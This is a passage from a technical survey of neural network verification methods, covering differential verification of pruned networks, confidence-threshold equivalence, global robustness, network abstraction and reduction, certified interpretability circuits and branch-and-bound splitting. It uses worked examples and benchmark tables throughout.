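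The differential zonotope still helped when pruned networks were trained further. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in the digit networks, then retrained the networks until their accuracy recovered. VeryDiff proved 484 properties with the differential zonotope and 106 without it. It also found 310 counterexamples, leaving about three quarters of the 3,200 queries unresolved.

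The comparison with NeuroDiff needed a separate experiment because NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. On this weaker property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries and NeuroDiff proved 121. On the digits, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff 410. VeryDiff also found far more counterexamples, 161 against 79 on ACAS Xu and 242 against 48 on the digits.

VeryDiff handles ReLU networks, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* extends this kind of analysis to convolutional layers and smoother activations such as GELU.

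### Why closeness does not prove the same class

For Top-1 equivalence, where both networks must always choose the same class, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer properties with the differential zonotope than without it. The counts were 885 versus 895 on the digit networks with 5% of their neurons removed, and 1,401 versus 1,433 on the retrained ones. Computing the differential zonotope took time that the tool could have spent on splitting.

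As with the 2τ rule, the obstacle is that a large region usually contains inputs where f's margin is close to zero. Tightening the difference bound does not remove this obstacle. Let m and m′ be the margins of f and f′ between two classes. A bound that keeps them within 0.2 of each other allows m = 0.1 and m′ = −0.1, and tightening it to 0.02 still allows m = 0.01 and m′ = −0.01.

Teuber and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that this is a limitation of differential verification in general, whatever kind of bound it uses. If f's margin m is at least 1 throughout the region and the two networks' margins differ by at most 0.2, then the second network's margin m′ is at least 0.8 and the class cannot change. But the margins of similar networks have similar ranges, so a tool that can prove m ≥ 1 for the first network can usually prove m′ > 0 for the second without a difference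 bound.

### Adding a confidence threshold

The difference bound becomes useful if f has to prefer its class by some minimum amount. If m is at least 0.5 and the margins differ by at most 0.2, then m′ is at least 0.3. Teuber and colleagues get this minimum from the confidence that a classifier reports. Most classifiers convert their scores z₁, z₂, … into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class i the value

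exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Their property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires f′ to choose the same class as f at every input where f's confidence is at least δ. Such a confidence implies a minimum margin. Multiplying out the condition gives

(1 − δ)·exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ × (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every rival j

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ t, where t = ln(δ/(1 − δ))

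The threshold t is 0 for δ = 0.5, about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99. By the 2τ rule, two networks whose scores differ by less than 1 must choose the same class wherever f's margin is at least 2, which means wherever its confidence is at least 88%. An ε-equivalence proof with ε = 1 therefore guarantees the same class for all of these inputs.

With two classes, the margin condition is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more classes, it also admits some less confident inputs. With five classes and δ = 0.9, for example, an input can meet the margin condition with a confidence as low as 69% if the four rivals have equal scores. The proof is still sound because it covers more inputs than it needs to, but it may fail because of an input to which the property does not apply.

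For each pair of classes i and j, VeryDiff solves a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints) instead of applying the 2τ rule directly. The constraints require that class i leads every other class by at least t in f, and that the outputs of the two networks differ as D prescribes. Under these constraints, VeryDiff maximizes the lead of class j over class i in f′. If no pair has a positive maximum, the property holds on the region.

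### Results on particle jets and rice

The main test used a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small, fast networks could help sort particle jets into five classes in real time. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons, removed 10% to 50% of the neurons, and retrained them briefly. They sought same-class guarantees on boxes that reached up to three standard deviations from the average input, far larger than the usual small neighbourhoods around test images.

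Real counterexamples disproved the guarantee in 1,427 of 1,600 queries. This is not surprising, since pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from 75% to below 50%. VeryDiff proved the guarantee in 77 of the other 173 queries within ten minutes each, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. On the queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

Again, the differential zonotope accounts for only a small part of the lead, since VeryDiff proved 73 queries without it. α,β-CROWN does not accept this kind of property directly, so Teuber and colleagues had to express it as an extra layer, which may have weakened the bounds.

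The differential zonotope mattered more for speed and for the most useful thresholds. Using it, the verifier proved the property for one lightly pruned network at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, the verifier had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits. The speedup reached a factor of 677 at δ = 0.99 but shrank as δ approached 1, where few inputs meet the threshold and the problem becomes easy anyway. Near δ = 0.5, the property becomes ordinary same-class equivalence, where the differential zonotope does not help. Teuber and colleagues expect the greatest benefit somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

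In a second set of networks, which distinguish two varieties of rice, the differential zonotope helped less when the weights had changed more. For networks that had only been pruned, VeryDiff proved 236 properties with the differential zonotope and 200 without it. For networks retrained after pruning, the counts were 347 and 339. The speedups also fell as the total difference between the weights grew, and they were smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

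### One network on two nearby inputs

The same techniques can compare two runs of a single network. Athavale and colleagues use them to prove global robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the class anywhere in a large region. Verifiers usually prove robustness only around individual test inputs. A classifier that uses more than one class cannot be robust at every input, because some almost identical inputs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary.

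A confidence threshold helps here too. In the asymmetric version of the property, if the network is confident about one input, it must give every nearby input the same class. The paper introduces a symmetric version, which requires this only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose a network with one input x gives the first class a score of x and the second a score of 0. Its confidence reaches 75% when x is at least 1.1 or at most −1.1. If inputs up to 1.5 apart count as nearby, the symmetric property holds, because confident inputs with different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails, because x = 1.1 and x = −0.4 get different classes. The symmetric version is weaker, but it is reasonable if the system rejects uncertain answers or passes them to a person.

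The inputs are no longer equal, so the differential zonotope cannot start at zero. Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. The obvious ways of writing this as zonotopes fail:

- If x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5e₁, they are always equal, and the analysis misses every pair that differs.
- If they have separate symbols, 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 + 0.5e₂, subtracting them allows a difference of up to 1. Giving the difference its own symbol, 0.1e₃, limits it correctly but loses its connection with x and y.
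- If y is x plus 0.1e₂, it can go as low as −0.1 or as high as 1.1, so the tool may report violations outside the region.

Athavale and colleagues instead split the perturbation between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

x − y = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃

The shared symbol e₁ moves both inputs together, while e₂ and e₃ each move a different input slightly. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that this construction describes exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1. They call it a differential halo zonotope.

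If a tool cut the region [0, 1] at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never compare 0.48 with 0.52. The TwoSafe tool avoids this by splitting the range of a noise symbol instead. Splitting e₁ at zero gives the overlapping intervals [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every permitted pair lies within at least one of them.

TwoSafe had two hours per problem. The lowest confidence threshold that Athavale and colleagues tried was 0.6, and these are the lowest ones for which it proved each property:

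| Network | ReLU neurons | Largest change per input | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

An earlier tool for the same property had handled networks of at most 15 ReLU neurons. Here it proved only the bar exam cases. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported spurious counterexamples.

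The activity network has 561 inputs, yet TwoSafe proved each of its properties in under 13 seconds without splitting. This may be partly because its training penalized large weights, which makes networks easier to verify. ACAS Xu was much harder, although it has only five inputs. The symmetric proof for a threshold of 0.6 took almost two hours and 168,798 splits.

For input changes of up to 0.01 on the activity network, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6. The counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs that get different classes, each with more than 60% confidence. It also disproves the asymmetric property, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that property directly. Neither property was settled at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. TwoSafe has no dedicated search for counterexamples, and such a search might have resolved some of these cases.

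A proof of this kind also guarantees nothing if the network never reaches the required confidence anywhere in the region, because the property then holds trivially. Athavale and colleagues looked for confident inputs at the centres of their zonotopes and found some for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any input.

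## Smaller and simplified networks with a guaranteed error

Difference bounds measure how far apart two finished networks can be. Someone who only needs a stand-in for verification can instead simplify the original network in steps whose error is known in advance. The simplified version has to be easier to verify, and its proof has to carry over to the original, but it doesn't have to be a good classifier or even an ordinary network.

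*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first proposal of this kind, in 2010. According to *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), they covered the graph of the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with rectangles. On the inputs [0, 1], for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.731, so a simplified neuron may output anything in [0.5, 0.731]. Because this over-approximates the original network, a proof carries over to it, but a violation may be spurious, in which case the analysis starts again with narrower rectangles. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 gives the output ranges [0.5, 0.622] and [0.622, 0.731]. Elboher and colleagues note that the refinement was chosen arbitrarily and that the method handled only a few dozen neurons.

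### Stand-ins that never fall below the original

Rectangles simplify each neuron but leave just as many of them. Elboher and colleagues reduce the number by merging neurons in a ReLU network. They write the property as an upper limit on a single output, f(x) ≤ c. For a classifier, this output could be a rival's score minus the correct class's score, with c = 0. They then build a stand-in g such that

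g(x) ≥ f(x) for every input x.

If g never exceeds c, neither does f. Because the sign of the error is known, a proof of this bound for g also holds for f, with no need to know τ or apply the allowance in the 2τ rule.

For this to work, every hidden neuron must affect the output in a known direction. A neuron is "increasing" if raising its value raises the output, and "decreasing" if raising its value lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections. Elboher and colleagues therefore split such a neuron into copies that receive the same inputs but keep different outgoing connections. They also separate positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so one neuron can become four. The enlarged network computes exactly the same function as the original.

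Two neurons of the same type in the same layer can merge into one. Each incoming weight of the new neuron is the larger of the two old weights if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones.

One step of an example in the paper merges the increasing neurons ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), whose outgoing weights are 8 and 4. The new neuron computes ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 12. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the largest output is 40 before the merger and 48 after it, both at the input (1, 0). The merged network is therefore enough to prove that the original output stays below 50. If the limit is 45, (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample because only the merged network exceeds the limit there. If the limit is 35, it is a real counterexample because both networks exceed it.

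The larger weight produces the larger value only if the incoming value is not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this condition holds in every layer except the first hidden layer, which receives the network's own inputs. At the input (0, −1), the two neurons above output 1 and 3, so the original gives 8 + 12 = 20 and the stand-in gives only 12. The paper states its lemma for every input, but the lemma needs an extra condition. An analyst can meet it by measuring each input from its lower limit, adjusting the biases to match, and giving a merged increasing neuron the larger bias.

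### The refinement loop

Elboher and colleagues use the stand-in in a loop known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Verify the stand-in. If it satisfies the property, so does the original.
2. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run it on the original. If the original also violates the property, the answer is final.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, split a merged neuron and return to step 1.

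The method uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. For each incoming weight of each original neuron, it multiplies the change that merging made to the weight by the change in the neuron's value at that input. It then splits off the neuron with the largest product. Suppose the merged neuron above also contains a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂). At the input (1, 0), the three original neurons output 4, 2 and 1, while the merged neuron outputs 4. Each neuron's largest product is 0 for the first, 2 × 2 = 4 for the second and 3 × 3 = 9 for the third, so the method splits off the third.

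Each split lowers the stand-in's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original's. Removing one counterexample may take several splits. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merger and ends with the enlarged copy of the original, so the loop always finishes if the underlying verifier does.

Elboher and colleagues added this loop to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, allowing up to 20 hours per query. Each network has 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs.

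| | 90 queries about aircraft advice | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final stand-in | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved. Merging was far faster on those, but it solved 88 fewer robustness queries. This is probably because a very coarse merged network is enough to settle most robustness queries immediately. The rest need so many splits that Marabou ends up with a network larger than the original, with up to 1,200 hidden neurons instead of 300.

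### Freezing neurons at a bound

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) showed in *Abstraction and Refinement* that much of this enlargement is unnecessary. Their tool, NARv, separates increasing neurons from decreasing ones but not positive weights from negative ones, so the network at most doubles in size.

NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the input region if the neuron is increasing and its lower bound if it is decreasing, so the output again can only rise. NARv then folds the constant into the next layer's biases and removes the neuron. In an example from the paper, a small network outputs 5 at a certain input. Merging two of its neurons raises this to 15, because their incoming weights are very different, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv uses whichever step is estimated to lose less accuracy. It must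 also track which steps depend on others, since undoing them in the wrong order could take the stand-in's output below the original's.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with Elboher and colleagues' tool on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each perturbation size, with a one-hour limit. Elboher and colleagues' tool can either merge as many neurons as possible at the start or stop merging once a sampled input violates the property on the merged network.

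| | NARv | Elboher and colleagues, early stop | Elboher and colleagues, full merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, inputs varying by 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| Solved, inputs varying by 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |
| Average time, 0.01 | 50 s | 629 s | 1,373 s |
| Average time, 0.04 | 169 s | 2,742 s | 3,035 s |
| Average hidden neurons in the stand-in, 0.04 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The older tool's stand-ins were more than twice the size of the original network. Stopping the merging early also did better here than full merging, whereas Elboher and colleagues had found full merging almost always faster. The best starting point evidently depends on the queries and the time limit.

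NARv also helped on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 600 hidden neurons. When each pixel could vary by 0.003, Marabou alone solved none of the 12 problems within ten hours each, while NARv with Marabou solved seven. The counts were the same at 0.004. On the easiest digit problems, though, NARv with Marabou took 100 seconds on average, compared with 60 for Marabou alone. Liu and colleagues tested NARv only with Marabou and Planet, another exact solver, so their results don't show whether merging would speed up a verifier based on fast bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN.

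### Merging neurons with an error interval

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, keep both ends of each removed neuron's interval. The smaller network then bounds the original network's output from above and below, so the method doesn't need to sort neurons into increasing and decreasing ones, and it works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

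The method reduces the network while propagating a zonotope through it. Before each hidden layer, it encloses the current zonotope in a box and propagates the box through that layer with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation and gives an output interval for every neuron. It then finds groups of neurons whose intervals all fit inside [y − t, y + t], for some value y and a tolerance t. It replaces each group with the constant y and adds the remaining error to the next layer's biases, which become intervals.

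Suppose two neurons have outputs a in [0.96, 1.00] and b in [0.94, 0.98], and a neuron in the next layer computes 2a − 1.5b + 0.5. With y = 0.97 and t = 0.03, both intervals fit. Replacing a and b with 0.97 contributes

2 × 0.97 − 1.5 × 0.97 = 0.485

The leftover errors are [−0.01, 0.03] for a and [−0.03, 0.01] for b, and together they contribute

2·[−0.01, 0.03] − 1.5·[−0.03, 0.01] = [−0.035, 0.105]

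The new bias is therefore 0.5 + 0.485 + [−0.035, 0.105] = [0.95, 1.09], and both neurons are gone.

The drawback is a new dependency problem. Suppose a and b rise and fall together, with a = 0.98 + 0.02e and b = 0.96 + 0.02e for e in [−1, 1], and the next neuron computes 1.02 + 0.01e. Its range is [1.01, 1.03], a seventh as wide as the interval in the bias. A zonotope would keep the shared symbol e and give this range exactly.

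The choice of y does not affect the result. Multiplying the original intervals by their weights gives [1.92, 2.00] − [1.41, 1.47] + 0.5, which is [0.95, 1.09] again. So the error depends on how much each neuron varies and on its outgoing weights, not on how similar the neurons are. A neuron that barely varies could be removed just as safely on its own, but when the method picks its groups from the data, it uses only groups with more than one member. If it removes a whole layer, the next layer gets exactly the intervals that interval bound propagation would give. A larger tolerance therefore moves the analysis from zonotopes towards plain intervals.

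Ladner and Althoff describe the look-ahead bounds as tight, which is true for the box, but the zonotope inside it may be much smaller. Neurons can then appear to vary more than they do, which makes the reduction less effective but still sound.

### How small the networks get

The following results are for two networks that classify digits, each with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, when each pixel could vary by 0.005. "Verified" is the share of images verified on the original network that the same analysis could still verify after the reduction.

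| Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

In the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes more neurons, but eventually some properties can no longer be proved. The tolerance hardly affects the size of the ReLU network, because most of the removed neurons output zero on the whole region and can be removed without error. The size of the region has a larger effect. When pixels could vary by only 0.001, about 30% of the ReLU network's neurons remained.

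The method can choose the tolerance automatically by starting with a very small share of the neurons and increasing that share each time the proof fails, until it returns to the original network. Unlike the loop by Elboher and colleagues, it doesn't use a counterexample to decide which neurons to restore.

Images are especially easy to reduce because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. On one convolutional digit classifier, an average of 28 of the 784 inputs remained, and the average verification time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. ACAS Xu networks are compact and kept 61% of their neurons, which cut the time for one property from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The original analysis could already solve most of these problems in seconds, so the results show that reduction saves time, but they don't show that harder properties can now be verified.

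A reduced network is valid only within the input region used to compute its intervals. A tool that splits the region can therefore reduce the network once and use the reduced network for every piece, as Ladner and Althoff did for ACAS Xu. They also mention an earlier method that shrank ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total by replacing weights with intervals. Its output sets had radii of up to 10¹⁷, although the networks' scores normally stay within about 0.5 of zero.

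### Similarity on sampled inputs

In DeepAbstract, Ashok and colleagues run a set of sample inputs through the network and record every neuron's outputs. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons in the same layer that have similar outputs. One neuron from each group stays as its representative. It keeps its incoming weights and takes over the outgoing weights of the others.

This compresses wide networks well. A digit classifier with six layers of 1,000 neurons lost 62% of its neurons and only 0.01% of its test accuracy. But neurons that agree on the samples can differ elsewhere. Take a network that computes

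ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

At the sample x = 0, both neurons output zero, so the measured distance between them is zero. If ReLU(x) becomes the representative, its outgoing weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the reduced network always outputs zero. The real error reaches 0.1 on the region [−0.1, 0.1].

The paper's theorem for carrying proofs back to the original network uses these measured distances. It is false as stated, because in this example it gives the output range [0, 0], while the true range is [−0.1, 0.1]. A guarantee requires a sound bound on the distance between each removed neuron and its representative over the whole region. If a removed neuron has outgoing weight w, and its output minus the representative's lies in [l, u], then adding w·[l, u] to the next layer's bias covers the error. Here the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and w = −1, which gives the correct range.

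With this correction, replacing a neuron with a representative can leave a smaller error than replacing it with a constant. For example, take the neurons ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x), with x in [−1, 1]. Replacing either with a constant leaves a large error, but replacing the first with the second leaves an error of at most 0.1. Proving this requires a tight bound on the difference between the two neurons.

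Even with the measured distances, the transfer soon stopped working. Ashok and colleagues used DeepPoly on a digit classifier with six layers of 300 neurons. DeepPoly could verify this classifier directly for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed | Images for which the proof carried over |
|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 |
| 15.3% | 190 |
| 18.1% | 63 |
| 19.4% | 0 |

The first row took 36 minutes. In the last row, DeepPoly still verified the reduced network itself for 196 images, so the error allowance alone caused the loss. Because the distances come from samples, even the 195 successes are not strict guarantees for the original network.

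### Certified circuits

Interpretability researchers also study reduced networks, mainly to understand the original rather than to verify it. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as neurons or image filters, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually fix everything outside it at zero or another constant and compare its outputs with the full model's on sample inputs.

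Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this comparison with a proof. (They build on earlier uses of verifiers to explain predictions in terms of inputs, including *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a 2025 paper on abstraction and refinement for such explanations.) They join the full model f and the circuit g in a product network and use α,β-CROWN to prove that

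|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region

where f(x) and g(x) are the two scores for the correct class. The region consists of small boxes around three images of the same class. The search begins with the full model and goes through its components one by one, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the bound still holds without it. The sampling-based version does the same but checks the bound only at the three images.

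Hadad and colleagues tested both versions on three image classifiers and on TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position from runway images. They produced at least 100 circuits for each network.

| Network | Components | Largest change per input | δ | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that met the bound | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
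| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the images used to find them. The certified circuits always met the bound and had only about one to three more components on average. The sampled search took less than a second, and the certified search took thousands of times longer.

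Hadad and colleagues allowed each query 45 seconds for splitting and recorded it as unknown if it was still unresolved. The search removes a component only after a proof, so a timeout leaves the component in the circuit. The finished circuit still satisfies the bound but may be larger than necessary. Timeouts also affect the percentages for sampled circuits, which exclude cases where the final check was inconclusive. These were at most 5% of cases in the table, too few to change the overall conclusion.

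The search can miss a smaller circuit even without timeouts. In one of the paper's examples, a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps them all, even though removing the first two together would leave the output unchanged.

Fixing the removed parts at zero is questionable, because the full model may never produce those values together. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits whose removed parts can take any combination of values that the full model produces in a region around the image, while the circuit's own input stays fixed. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros met this condition. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 46%, excluding the 31% of cases that timed out, so the true share could be between 32% and 63%. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took an average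 of 90 minutes each.

Larger regions also require larger circuits. When each pixel of a digit could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew from about 16 of the 34 neurons to 29. Circuits of that size are still correct, but they explain little because they contain most of the network.

As with QEBVerif, a bound on one class's score does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. In another test on the digits, Hadad and colleagues bounded the change in every score by 4. The certified circuits then needed 28 neurons, and the 2τ rule guarantees agreement with the full model only where the full model's top score leads by more than 8. A different test required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. These circuits needed only 12 neurons, but the search took about 11 minutes per circuit instead of 6.

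## Resolving inconclusive results by splitting, exact solving and counterexample search

After an "unknown" result, a verifier can split the problem into easier pieces and bound each one, which mainly helps when the property is true. It can also search for an input that breaks the property, which mainly helps when the property is false. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a standard counterexample search and then bounds the output without splitting. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but completed only 161 of the 418 proofs. α,β-CROWN, which also splits, completed all 418 proofs.

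### Splitting the input region

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2x), with x in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, and the layer-by-layer method gives [−0.1, 0.1] for f − f′. Now cut the region at x = 0:

- For x in [−1, 0], both neurons are inactive, so the difference lies in [0, 0].
- For x in [0, 1], both neurons are active and the difference is 0.1x, which lies in [0, 0.1].

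Together the two pieces give the exact range, [0, 0.1]. The cut alone does not achieve this, because subtracting the two output ranges on the right-hand piece still gives [−2, 2.1].

Paulsen and colleagues cite an earlier result that a finite number of splits makes the interval analysis of a ReLU network as accurate as desired. A tool that keeps splitting will therefore eventually prove that two networks differ by less than ε, provided the true difference stays below ε by some margin. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit. Tools avoid some of this growth by splitting one input at a time and discarding each piece once they have proved it, so the number of pieces depends heavily on which inputs they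 split.

Paulsen and colleagues give an example with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

Interval arithmetic gives [5, 15] + [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [4, 17]. Halving the range of x₁ gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], which together still cover [4, 17], so the split doubles the work without tightening the bound. Halving the range of x₂ gives [5, 15] and [5, 16], whose union, [5, 16], is the exact range.

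### ReluDiff's rule for choosing the input

ReluVal, the single-network verifier, splits the input with the most influence on the output. It estimates this influence by multiplying the width of the input's interval by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. This method can pick the wrong input when two networks are compared, because an input may strongly affect both outputs but barely affect their difference. ReluDiff therefore multiplies the width by the difference between the two networks' gradients.

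It computes each gradient as an interval, working backwards from the output. An unstable neuron has a slope of 0 for some inputs and 1 for others, so the interval has to allow for both. In a small example from the paper, x₁ lies in an interval 1.5 wide and x₂ in one 1 wide:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of f | 1.1 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Gradient of f′ | 1.2 | [−1, 0] |
| Width × largest gradient of f | 1.65 | 0.5 |
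| Width × largest gradient difference | 0.15 | 1 |

ReluVal would split x₁, and ReluDiff splits x₂. (The paper subtracts the gradients in one order in its definition and in the other order in the example. The table uses the largest absolute value, which is the same either way.)

These gradients fit, for instance, the networks

f = ReLU(1.1x₁) − ReLU(0.5x₂) and f′ = ReLU(1.2x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

with x₁ in [0, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. Before any split, ReluDiff's rules bound f′ − f by [−0.25, 0.4]. Halving x₁ leaves this interval unchanged, while halving x₂ reduces it to [−0.25, 0.15], the exact range. The rule is still only a heuristic, and Paulsen and colleagues note that nobody has an efficient way to find the best order of splits.

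### Splitting on unstable neurons

Input splitting is less effective when the boundary where a neuron switches is diagonal, as it usually is. In the two-input example with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], the first neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original network and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the rounded copy, so it switches along a different diagonal line in each.

A tool can instead split on the neuron itself. In one case, the neuron's value before the ReLU is at most zero, so the output is zero. In the other, the value is at least zero, so the ReLU has no effect. Splitting both neurons in the pair above gives three cases rather than four, because the copy's value is always at least 0.5 higher than the original's, so the original cannot be active while the copy is inactive. One of the three cases is a thin wedge between the two lines, where only the copy is active.

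With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases, however many inputs the network has. Once a case fixes every neuron, both networks are affine on the remaining region, and a linear program finds the largest difference exactly. Neuron splitting is therefore complete, but 30 unstable neurons can produce a billion cases. PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier that came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

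The number of unstable neurons is partly a matter of how someone has written the network down. For any value z and any constant t,

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

so a neuron that is always active can be rewritten as two neurons that switch at t. One set of competition problems, Relusplitter, makes verification harder by destabilizing neurons without changing the function that the network computes. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this set, and PyRAT solved 94.

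Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and computes a bound for one of them. If the bound proves the property there, the verifier discards the subproblem. Otherwise, it runs the network on the suspected counterexample and splits the subproblem in two if the counterexample is spurious. An empty list means that the query is unsatisfiable.

An exact solver can do the same work on a single system of constraints. Let an unstable neuron have the value n before the ReLU, with n in [l, u], and the output y. A mixed-integer program describes it with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

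y ≥ 0, y ≥ n, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ n − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these constraints force y = n, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle of the convex relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and branches on the a's, so it too may have to check 2ᵏ cases. Tighter bounds l and u reduce the number of unstable neurons before the solver starts. QEBVerif passes its unresolved cases to a solver of this kind, and α,β-CROWN uses one for smaller networks.

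### Better branching

A poor split near the top of the search wastes a lot of computation because the tool repeats the same work in both halves. α,β-CROWN normally shortlists neurons with a quickly computed score, tries a split on each one, and keeps the split that works best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks two splits ahead instead of one. This takes much more computation, so the method does it only near the top of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

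In the verifier Marabou, they score a trial split by the number of unstable neurons it makes stable. If it fixes a neurons in one branch and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1)

A split that fixes 5 neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that fixes 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores about 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because an unbalanced split leaves its harder half almost as hard as the original problem.

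The trial splits also produce information that the tool can reuse. Suppose that a neuron's value lies in [0.2, 3] in one branch and in [0.1, 4] in the other. Since the two branches cover the whole problem, the neuron is active everywhere and the tool never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues use this information in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where a tighter bound on one neuron can lead to a looser bound later. In the best case across the two tools, lookahead solved 57% more problems than the existing branching rules.

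If the property is false, the order in which a tool visits its subproblems affects how quickly it finds a counterexample. Oliva, the method by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, first visits the subproblems most likely to contain one. It judges this by how many splits produced the subproblem and how badly the over-approximation violates the property. In their example, the two halves of the problem have worst values of −2 and −1.8. Oliva splits the half with −2 first and finds the counterexample there, making five visits instead of the seven that ordinary branch and bound makes. A second version sometimes visits less promising subproblems early in the search, in case the estimates are misleading.

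On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing methods for digit classifiers and up to 80 times as fast for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found it particularly efficient on problems that had counterexamples. This is expected because a good search order can reach a counterexample sooner, while a proof has to cover every subproblem in any order.

### Reusing what one branch has proved

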